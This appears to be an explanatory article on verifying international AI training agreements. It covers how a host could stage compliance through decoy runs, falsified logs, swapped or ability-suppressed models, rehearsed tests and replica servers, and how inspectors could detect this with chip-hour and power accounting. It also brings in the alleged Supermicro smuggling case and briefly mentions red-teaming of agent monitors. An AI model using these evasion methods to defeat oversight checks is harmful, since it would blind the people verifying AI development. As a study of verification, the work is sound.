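# Decoy Training Runs and Staged Compliance in AI Inspections

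## What a witnessed training run is meant to prove

In an AI training inspection, an outside person or body (the inspector) visits a company or state (the host) to check whether it is building an AI model within agreed rules. The rules might limit how much computing goes into a model, require safety tests before release, or forbid further work on a model whose risks nobody can yet manage. A host that wants the benefits of such an agreement without its limits has a reason to deceive the inspector. In a decoy training run, the host shows the inspector a real run that follows every rule and secretly carries out another. Staged compliance is a broader term that also covers falsified records and rehearsed tests.

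Whether an inspector can detect a staged training run depends on what the visit has to establish. That is easier to explain once the reader knows how a developer makes a model.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, one near the limit of what any developer can build, is a neural network whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text (a token) across an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. Staff then test the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior.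 If they are satisfied, they release it by copying the weights to the servers that answer customers.

A training run is one continuous computation that produces or changes a model's weights. A finished model is usually the product of several runs, because developers go back to training after a bad test, branch off variants and abandon some of them. During each run, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, mainly so that the run can restart from one when chips fail. These copies are called checkpoints, and for an inspector the series of checkpoints is the nearest thing to a history of the run.

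The usual unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Chips never reach their advertised speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other, and utilization is the share of the theoretical peak that goes into useful model arithmetic. Together these give the size of a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

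If 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, run for 90 days at 40% utilization, they provide 21.6 million chip-hours and about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The total can also be estimated from the model. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. (If a network uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count.) Training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the hardware figure. An inspector can use this agreement as a rough test of a host's records, but the test covers only the chips that the host included in the calculation.

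### Four claims and the subgoals behind them

An inspector who approves a witnessed run accepts four claims from the host. The first is that the run happened as recorded, meaning that the recorded code, run on the recorded data, produced these checkpoints. The second is that the model the inspector tested and the host released is the one that came out of the run. Weights are stored in a file, which a host can swap or alter with a little extra training. The third is that the host did not prepare the test results for the visit. The fourth is that no other large run took place.

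In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the fullest framework for sorting such claims. They assume that hosts confidentially declare what computing they own and how they used it. The inspector then has two goals, to verify that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Each goal covers two kinds of violation. A declaration may be false, or it may accurately describe a forbidden use. An undeclared run may use computing clusters that the inspector knows about, or clusters that the host has hidden.

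| What the host claims | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| The run happened as recorded | 1.A: declared uses of computing are accurate | Authenticity |
| The tested and released model is the one the run produced | 1.A, applied to the model's outputs as well as its training | Authenticity |
| The host did not prepare the test results for the visit | 1.B: declared models, data and code have the required properties | Authenticity |
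| No other large run took place | 2.A: no undeclared large uses of declared clusters; 2.B: no undeclared large clusters | Completeness |

Subgoal 1.B is to determine whether a model meets the rule, for instance whether it scores below some limit on a test of weapons knowledge. A rehearsed result would make that answer unreliable, so the claim about preparation is a precondition of 1.B rather than part of it. Baker and colleagues observe that a dishonest party might recognize a test from its wording or its network address and fake the response, and that showing the host the questions in advance makes cheating easier. They leave the quality of the tests to other research.

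The last claim also needs a numerical threshold for "large." Baker and colleagues apply the word to computing that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. They say inspectors might in practice set the threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. The claim doesn't cover runs below the threshold, but lowering it would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even consumer hardware. It would also be hard to tell small violations from noise using methods based on sampling and estimates.

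In this framework, showing that every large use is compliant requires showing both that every declared large use is compliant and that there are no undeclared large uses. Even then, a host could combine a small violation on declared chips with a small one on hidden chips, and the total could be large. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold for the whole.

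### Why a decoy passes every authenticity check

An authenticity check tests whether the run on display is what the host says it is, while a completeness check tests whether the host left anything large out of its declaration. A decoy run is a real training run, so it can pass an authenticity check even if the host left something large undeclared.

Suppose that the site hosting the 10,000-chip run holds 30,000 chips in total. The inspector repeats randomly chosen segments of the training on trusted chips, and the results match. The released model is the one that the run produced, and it passes tests that the host had never seen. These checks correctly authenticate the witnessed run, but they provide no evidence about how the other 20,000 chips were used. Over the same 90 days, at the same speed and utilization, those chips can perform 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a run twice as large as the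 witnessed one. Stronger authenticity checks would not help detect such a run, because they would only raise the inspector's confidence in the witnessed one.

This also makes a decoy more attractive than forgery. A decoy's record is accurate, so it has none of the errors an inspector could find in a forged one. The decoy uses 21.6 million chip-hours here, but the host gets a working model that it can sell and may have meant to train anyway.

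Authenticity checks can expose a hidden run in one situation, when the host moves weights from it into the declared product. The declared record then no longer explains the finished model, and the mismatch may show. A host can avoid this by keeping the hidden run's model for its own use. Baker and colleagues make the related point that inspecting only public AI products would miss private uses such as cyberattacks, large disinformation operations and unsafe research.

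To expose the decoy in the example, the inspector has to start from the whole site's computing capacity. Thirty thousand chips running for 90 days supply 64.8 million chip-hours. The declared run accounts for 21.6 million, and the host must explain the other 43.2 million. Nuclear inspectors work similarly. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how facilities give the International Atomic Energy Agency an itemized list of all their nuclear material, which the agency compares with its own inspectors' measurements. The paper proposes a similar hardware inventory for data centers, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no body has the power to demand one.

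Baker and colleagues prefer to count AI computing because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to find. The count works only if the inspector knows how many chips there are. A host can account for all the computing at one site while running more chips at a second site the inspector doesn't know about.

Inspectors of training runs lack a check that missile inspectors once had. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Because any missile leaving the factory had to pass through the gate, the inspectors could check that they had missed none. A data center has no equivalent, since weights leave it over a cable. Andersson Sundén, Leklem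 and Maheshwari, who use the missile case to introduce their study of arms control inspections, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, point out another difference. A banned substance is either present or absent, but finding a cluster of chips shows little about its use, because the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No public agreement sends inspectors to training runs. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen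 in November, they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a more ambitious plan, an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data center computations but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around checks based on chips and sensors until research makes substantial progress, but that programs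 for whistleblowers and staff interviews could start sooner.

The newest contribution is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24. It discusses how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims and distinguishes three complementary approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity and call for more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements. It is encouraging that researchers from both countries could write such a paper together, but it commits neither government to anything.

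The United States now has a voluntary basis for outside checks on AI companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and oversight by a board committee. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

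Unlike the inspector, these auditors will judge whether a company's controls on its models work. Neither the accord's four layers nor the December deadlines include an account of all the company's computing, so an auditor could do everything the accord requires and never learn of a run that the company chose not to mention.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has come closer to the inspector's position. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". METR's staff had already been working there since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount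 and AI use. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and concluded that its models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate.

METR probably saw more of a frontier developer than almost any other outsider has, but the public saw far less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers must still largely trust METR's judgment, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept a host's compliance on that basis.

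A completeness check depends on the same sensitive material. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly for commercial reasons. Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. That check would have been the closest part of the assessment to compute accounting, although a breakdown of the total would not show whether the total was right.

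The rest of METR's work in 2026 is less like an inspection. METR lists reviews of companies' risk reports, evaluations of models before release, and three-week attempts to defeat the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. All of it depends on the developer's cooperation. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of the report and other material, and METR's staff said at the time that their practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

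## How a host could stage what inspectors see

A developer trying to game a review like METR's would mostly have to falsify documents. A host has more to prepare for an on-site inspection, because the inspector also looks at chips, talks to staff and tests a model.

In the simplest deception, the host obeys the rules only while the inspector is present. Because any run can restart from a checkpoint, the host can stop a forbidden one the evening before a visit, put the chips on lawful work, and resume when the inspector has gone. At a site with 30,000 chips, a two-week visit takes 10.1 million chip-hours from the forbidden run, but the host can sell those hours to customers. The host needs no special staff or equipment. Everything the inspector sees is real, but the visit covers less than 4% of the year. The traces are in records from before and after the visit, which show job activity and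 electricity use changing abruptly as the inspector arrives and leaves, or in a later model that is better than the declared runs can explain.

### Six forms of staging

A host can also deceive inspectors by showing them something misleading. The costs below are for the example site, which has 30,000 chips and a declared run on 10,000 of them.

| Form | What the inspector sees | What is true | What the host spends | What trace remains |
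|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy run | A real run that follows the rules | Another large run is under way on other chips | 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days and a team to run it, partly recovered if the model is useful | Chips, electricity and engineers' time that declared work can't account for |
| Falsified records | Logs and checkpoints of a permitted run | The run was larger, or used forbidden data or methods | Almost no computing to edit logs, but up to a full run for convincing checkpoints; a few engineers for weeks | Disagreement with copies that the host can't edit, such as the utility's bills |
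| A different model put forward for testing | A model that passes | The host keeps or releases a more dangerous one | A few thousand chip-hours; a handful of engineers for days | Weights that don't match the run's last checkpoint; a released product that behaves differently |
| Rehearsed tests | The right model, passing | The host knew the questions and trained the model on them | A few thousand chip-hours; someone with access to the questions | High scores on old questions and worse ones on new questions |
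| Coached or substituted staff | Consistent, reassuring interviews | Those who know about the violation are absent or have rehearsed | No chips; days of preparation for everyone involved | Identical wording; payroll, door and code records naming people the inspector never met |
| Replica or borrowed hardware | Full racks with the right serial numbers | The declared chips are elsewhere | Replicas and a crew to install them, or real chips out of use while in transit; weeks | Freight records; low electricity use; one serial number at two sites |

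A decoy takes more resources than any other form of staging, and the host faces a trade-off in choosing its size. Putting 20,000 chips on the decoy leaves 21.6 million chip-hours to explain instead of 43.2 million, but it also halves the computing available for the undeclared run. The obvious cover story is that the remaining chips are answering customers' requests, which a large developer's chips do anyway. The host also needs two teams of engineers, or one team that knows about both runs.

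For simple lies, falsifying records takes fewer resources than staging a decoy run. Suppose the 10,000-chip run used 15 trillion tokens instead of the declared 10 trillion. It then took about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP and lasted 135 days, not 90. The extra 10.8 million chip-hours left entries in the job and repair logs, which the host can edit, but they also raised the electricity bill, and the utility has its own copy of that. Checkpoints are harder to forge than logs because the recorded training must produce each one from the one before it. If the inspector is going to repeat randomly chosen segments of the training, the host may have to actually train the false series of checkpoints, which would amount to a decoy run.

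A host can use little compute to produce a different model to show inspectors, by giving the real model some extra training that suppresses a dangerous ability. On the 500-billion-weight model, training on a further billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 2,100 chip-hours, one ten-thousandth of the original run. If the inspector can reach the model only through the host's own connection, the host might not need to change the weights at all, because a filter on that connection can intercept dangerous questions before they reach the model.

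A host can rehearse a test by training the model on the inspector's questions beforehand. The inspector is then testing the right model. If the rehearsal happened during the declared run, comparing the model's weights with the last checkpoint won't reveal it. The host only needs the questions, which may come from a leak or from an earlier visit where the inspector used the same ones.

A host can coach its staff without using any chips, but this gets harder as more people know about the violation. If 40 engineers worked on an undeclared run, the host must either brief all 40 or keep some away and explain their absence, and each person briefed learns that there is something to hide. Substitutes for the absent engineers know less and are easier to expose. Someone who wasn't there will struggle to describe what went wrong in the third week of a run, and the history of changes to the training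 code lists the people who fixed it. A host can also influence which inspectors come or what they examine.

A host that has declared its chips and then moved them could fill the gaps with replica hardware. Servers commonly hold eight chips each, so a host that sent 20,000 chips to a hidden site would need 2,500 replica servers. It could instead borrow working hardware, but it would have to find an owner willing to lend it. The loan would also leave two sets of freight records, and an inspector who visited the host's and lender's sites on the same day would find hardware missing from one of them.

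A host would probably combine several of these methods. A decoy run leaves some chip-hours unexplained, so the host falsifies the job log for the other chips, and then the engineers who run those chips need a story that matches the log. Each added deception hides one trace and brings more people into the secret. The expense of a decoy run may deter some hosts, but swapping a model or rehearsing a test costs so little that inspectors can't rely on expense as a deterrent.

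### Companies acting alone and companies with state backing

How far an inspector can trust the traces depends on who else is taking part in the deception. A company that deceives its own government normally gets no help from its utility or bank. Those firms keep records for their own billing, which the government can compel them to hand over, and they would risk prosecution if they helped. The company would have to bribe or fool each of them separately and make sure their figures agreed.

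A state that backs the deception can order utilities, customs officers, domestic chip makers and cloud providers to supply false figures, and can punish anyone who refuses. Their records may then agree perfectly and still be worthless as evidence. The inspector has to rely on direct measurements and on records that people outside the state's reach keep for their own reasons.

| Subject | Trustworthy if a company acts alone | Still trustworthy if the state colludes |
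|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | The utility's meters and bills | Inspectors' own sealed meters; satellite images of power and cooling equipment |
| Chip purchases | Sales records of chip and server makers | Sales records of foreign makers |
| Rented computing | Cloud providers' bills | Bills from providers outside the state's control |
| Imports | Customs records at both ends | Customs records of the exporting country |
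| Payments and staff | Bank, tax and payroll records | Foreign banks' records of cross-border payments |

The right-hand column has a serious gap because a state that makes its own AI chips can supply a hidden site without creating a foreign sales record. The inspector would need another way to estimate how many chips the state's factories produced.

Even where a company acts alone, a supplier's sales record can show the right number of chips delivered to a buyer but the wrong current location. Suppliers' staff also have a motive to believe a suspicious customer, or to help one, because suppliers earn money from each sale.

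### The Supermicro replica servers

Both problems appear in the one well-documented case of staged AI hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with evading that rule by diverting servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California manufacturer that builds Nvidia's AI chips into data center machines. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, was then a board member and its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer." Supermicro faces no charges and isn't named in the indictment, but it has confirmed that the case concerns people associated with it.

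The following account is the prosecution's, and no jury has heard it yet. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1," to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. From late April to mid-May 2025 alone, at least $510 million worth went to China. At an assumed price of $400,000 per eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, well over the number at the example site.

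Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and names the Chinese company Alibaba as one of several final customers. Both claims come from unnamed sources, and US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies involvement. Bloomberg's reporters couldn't reach OBON.

Supermicro's sales to Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million in the quarter that ended in June 2024. The sudden growth led Supermicro's compliance team to begin an audit and pause shipments that October. The team paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed. Chang and Company-1's executives allegedly managed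 the auditors' access. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

The team ordered another audit for August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had left for China, and the defendants filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the organizers arranged meals and van transport for the crew doing the work on site. At least one auditor hardly tested the replicas, according to allegations reported by KION, a local news outlet. Sun allegedly sent photos and videos of the staged servers to the auditor, who was off-site enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

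Neither prosecutors nor Supermicro has published the result of that audit. Several days after the visit, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export rules, asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. Something in the audit may have alarmed officials, or they may already have had their own suspicions. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) thought the compliance team had apparently failed to detect the "Potemkin warehouse." That seems a fair reading of the August visit, although the same team had already stopped shipments twice because it found the customer suspicious.

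In December 2025 the Commerce Department did its own inspection of Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors say that Sun and a broker prepared for it by reusing some of the August replicas. They unboxed the machines, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and repacked everything in Supermicro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) connects this footage with the company's own audit, but the Justice Department places it before the Commerce inspection. The indictment also says that Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026).

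Prosecutors call this an "attempt to pass" the inspection and have not said what the officer concluded that day. The attempt didn't get the customer cleared, and the hold on shipments was still in force when the indictment became public in March 2026.

How the scheme was first exposed isn't public either. Prosecutors have described the camera footage and encrypted messages in which the participants discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep the compliance team from finding out. Bloomberg also compared the indictment with commercial import data. OBON's imports of AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause and rose steeply in April and May 2025, about when prosecutors say the $510 million worth of servers went to China. This fits the identification of OBON as Company-1, but import records can't show whether the servers later left Thailand.

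*China-Linked AI Chip Smuggling Network* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) recounts another prosecution in which the first break came when an employee of a US logistics company spoke up, which let the government put an undercover agent in the warehouse to watch the unpacking. The Wire China describes relabeling outside the Supermicro case, in an alleged operation where workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN," an invented brand. The workers received instructions through a group chat with 20 to 30 members, any of whom could have disclosed the scheme.

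On October 8, 2026, Sun, one of the three defendants in the Supermicro case, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and awaits sentencing in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea makes it much harder to doubt that there was a scheme. But it isn't clear from press reports which details of the staging Sun admitted, so the hair dryer and the entertained auditor are still allegations.

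Sun's plea doesn't establish anyone else's guilt, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had pleaded not guilty, but Constantin wrote in October that he had not appeared in court.

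In August 2026 Supermicro (2026) announced that an investigation by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had left by then. The company also said that its compliance staff had acted in good faith, and that it had disciplined or dismissed employees in sales, technical support and business development. Gerut notes that an earlier board-led inquiry, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone was evading the rules, although prosecutors allege that the scheme was already running. Reviewing the paperwork for a few sales was unlikely to expose the scheme, since the defendants allegedly falsified the paperwork. Nvidia has since reportedly tightened its own checks on AI servers (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten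 AI server checks further*).

### From labels to working chips

A host could fool an auditor who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers, because anyone can copy boxes and labels. A replica that computes like an AI server is harder to make, because it would need the chips that the host has sent away. A better test is to have the hardware run a computation that the inspector chooses.

In a warehouse, the inspector could pick servers at random, have them plugged in and watch them run. If one server in ten is a replica, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one. In the warehouses that prosecutors describe, the first replica chosen would have failed this test. The inspector must choose the servers in person, because photographs from the host show only what the host has chosen. Thousands of servers left in storage would also be suspicious, because AI servers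 are expensive and lose value quickly.

Inside a working data center, the inspector could test all the servers at once. Suppose the inspector gives each of the 2,500 servers a different job of 10^18 operations, based on random numbers generated on the spot. A server with eight chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% utilization, needs a little over five minutes. If the limit is six minutes, no server has time to do a second job for a neighbor. If only 500 of the servers are real, about 500 correct answers come back in time. Cheaper chips in a replica's case could also produce the right answer, but they would miss the deadline. The inspector can repeat a sample of the jobs on a trusted machine to check the answers.

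The host could cheat this test by forwarding the jobs over a cable to real servers at another site and displaying the answers as if the replicas had produced them. This is feasible because the instructions and answers can both be short. The inspector could prevent it by disconnecting the site from outside networks during the test, or detect it by measuring whether each rack draws as much electricity as working chips should. Borrowed servers would still pass, because they are real and on site. The test shows how many working chips are present that day, but not who owns them or what they were used for the week before.

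## Accounting for the site's chip-hours and electricity

To find out what the chips did in the weeks before a visit, an inspector can account for all of the site's chip-hours. If the declared uses leave too few hours for a forbidden run, the host can't have carried one out on those chips, however good its decoy was. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the inspector's task this way and warns that most methods of classifying a chip's activity make this argument difficult.

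The procedure has five steps:

1. Count the chips. A timed computing test shows how many work on the day of the visit. Cameras, seals and return visits show whether the number changes afterward.
2. Meter their active hours. A meter on each server's power supply records when its chips are working.
3. List the declared uses. The host names every training run, set of experiments and customer service that used the chips, and keeps the code, data and results for checking.
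4. Convert each use to chip-hours.
5. Subtract the declared uses from the total and examine the remainder.

### A site with 20,000 chips

Suppose a site has 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the inspection covers 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. The host declares one run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. At that rate a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the run accounts for 20.8 million chip-hours. The other 22.4 million could be enough for a second run of the same size.

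The 40% utilization figure comes from the host, which has a reason to understate it. If its engineers reached 50%, the declared run took only 16.7 million chip-hours. The account would still attribute 20.8 million to that run, hiding 4.2 million chip-hours, enough for 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the higher utilization. The host could truthfully explain all the site's other chip-hours and still have done a secret run a quarter the size of the declared one.

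The simplest explanation for the remainder is that the other chips were idle, which electricity use can test. If a working chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, and an idle one draws 0.4 kW, the site would use 60.5 GWh over 90 days with all the chips working, but about 38 GWh with only the declared run. A second run that filled the remainder would raise the site's electricity use by nearly 60%, enough for even a crude meter to detect.

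The same meter would not expose the understated utilization, because the 4.2 million chip-hours use roughly the same electricity whether they go to the declared run or a secret one. The total stays near 38 GWh either way. The inspector also learns less if the host says the other chips were busy with customers' requests. If that were true, the total would be about 52 GWh, at an assumed average of 1 kW for a chip doing that work. The inspector would then have to show that the chips were serving customers and not training.

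### Final runs and experiments

A large remainder isn't suspicious in itself, because developers use most of their research computing for work other than the final training runs that produce their released models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, broke down OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2024. It took the total from press reports and estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI published or released between April 2024 and March 2025, leaving out the trial runs that prepared for it. By this estimate, most of OpenAI's research and development computing went to research and experiments. Epoch AI reports that final runs were also a small share of such spending at Z.ai and MiniMax.

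These estimates are in dollars. OpenAI rented most of its chips in 2024, so dollars are a fair guide to its chip-hours. They are a poorer guide to FLOP because chips sit idle more often in experiments than in final runs. Jobs fail, engineers debug them, and chips wait for the next job.

Witnessing one run, even a genuine one, leaves most of a developer's research computing unexplained. If final runs took a tenth of the total (an assumed figure), the host would still have to explain nine chip-hours for every one the inspector had witnessed. The honest explanation may be that those hours went to thousands of small jobs, many of which failed.

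Nobody can check all of those jobs, but an inspector can learn a lot from a sample by drawing chip-hours at random instead of jobs, because large jobs are then more likely to come up. Suppose the host attributes the 22.4 million remaining chip-hours to experiments, but 5.2 million of them went to a secret run of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization. Each draw has a 23% chance of finding a false entry, and 20 draws have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. For each draw, the inspector asks for the code, data and results of the job the host listed for that chip and hour, and re-runs part of it. To pass, the host would need genuine results for work those chips never did, and would have to compute them somewhere.

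If the host rents its chips, the cloud provider can produce much of the account independently. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers multiply peak speed, utilization, active time and number of chips for each job, add up each customer's jobs, and compare the total with the hours they billed. Because this check intrudes on customers, the paper proposes limiting it to large users in places with a high risk of forbidden uses. Providers would also need to share information, since a customer could split its work among several of them.

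### Three ways to credit declared work

The hardest step is converting declared work to chip-hours. According to Baker and colleagues, an AI chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the engineers, and there is no simple way to measure it. They describe three accounting methods that handle this problem differently.

One method assumes that the host worked efficiently:

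chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

The inspector confirms the declared FLOP separately, and deliberately assumes a high utilization. At 50%, the declared run in the example explains only 16.7 million chip-hours, so the host gains nothing by secretly reaching 50%. But an honest host that ran at 40% is left with 4.2 million chip-hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the utilization figure on what developers have achieved with similar work on similar clusters, or on a theoretical model of the job, but they expect significant error to remain. Inspectors also need to check the chips' peak speed, because a chip maker in the host's country might understate it. They could compare the chips with known ones, or take a few apart and scan their circuits.

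An inspector can also estimate operations from electricity, by measuring the energy the chips used and multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per joule. In the example, a working chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and draws 1.4 kW, so it performs about 2.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The declared run's 29 GWh then corresponds to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the declared amount.

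This method has to allow for repeated operations. During training, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them when needed, so the chips perform more operations than the model strictly requires. If the host repeats the whole prediction step, training takes eight operations per weight per token instead of six, and the run in the example takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^25. A host that claims to repeat the step but has enough memory to avoid it can use the spare 10^25 FLOP for other work. An agreement could cap repeated operations or forbid them, although forbidding them would make training substantially less efficient. This problem doesn't normally arise when a finished model answers requests, because the chips have nothing to recalculate.

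A subtler trick exploits differences between servers. Suppose that with the same energy, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do 200 units of A or 100 of B. The host declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but swaps the jobs and completes 200 units of each, leaving half the work undeclared. Baker and colleagues would counter this by requiring hosts to assign jobs to servers efficiently.

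The remaining method is pattern matching. The inspector counts a chip-hour as explained if the chip's power use over time, or the flow of data in and out of it, looks like that of a declared job whose results have passed other checks. The inspector learns the expected pattern by running the job on similar trusted hardware, or the host derives it from a model of the job. The host might defeat the comparison by squeezing the declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern, and Baker and colleagues list this as a problem that needs research. Pattern matching works well alongside an assumed utilization, since a new technique that makes training unexpectedly fast may also change its pattern.

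### Why power bounds computation without measuring it

Every operation uses energy, so a site's electricity use limits how much computing it can have done. But the energy per operation varies, and the host controls most of what affects it. Multiplying zeros uses less energy than multiplying varied numbers because it switches fewer transistors. Operations on 8-bit numbers use much less energy than operations on 32-bit ones. Raising a chip's clock speed usually means raising its voltage, which increases the energy each operation uses.

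Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much a host could hide by exploiting this. They divide the energy that a perfect meter records into three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The inspector knows the total energy used and the number of declared operations, but not how much energy each operation took. The inspector therefore has to allow for the possibility that an honest host ran energy-intensive operations. A dishonest host can do the declared work with less energy, keep overhead low, and use the energy left over for hidden work.

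The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work occupies. The most the host can hide, as a fraction of that capacity, is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) / energy per hidden operation + allowance for overhead

time limit = (1 − h) × speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones

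Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. A declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51. Uncertainty about overhead added 0.26 to the energy limit. The chip's advertised speed for 8-bit operations is twice its speed for 16-bit ones. The host can hide the most work when declared work takes up 42% of the chips' time (h = 0.42). Both limits then equal 1.16, so the inspector can't rule out hidden work amounting to 116% of what the machine could have done in the declared format.

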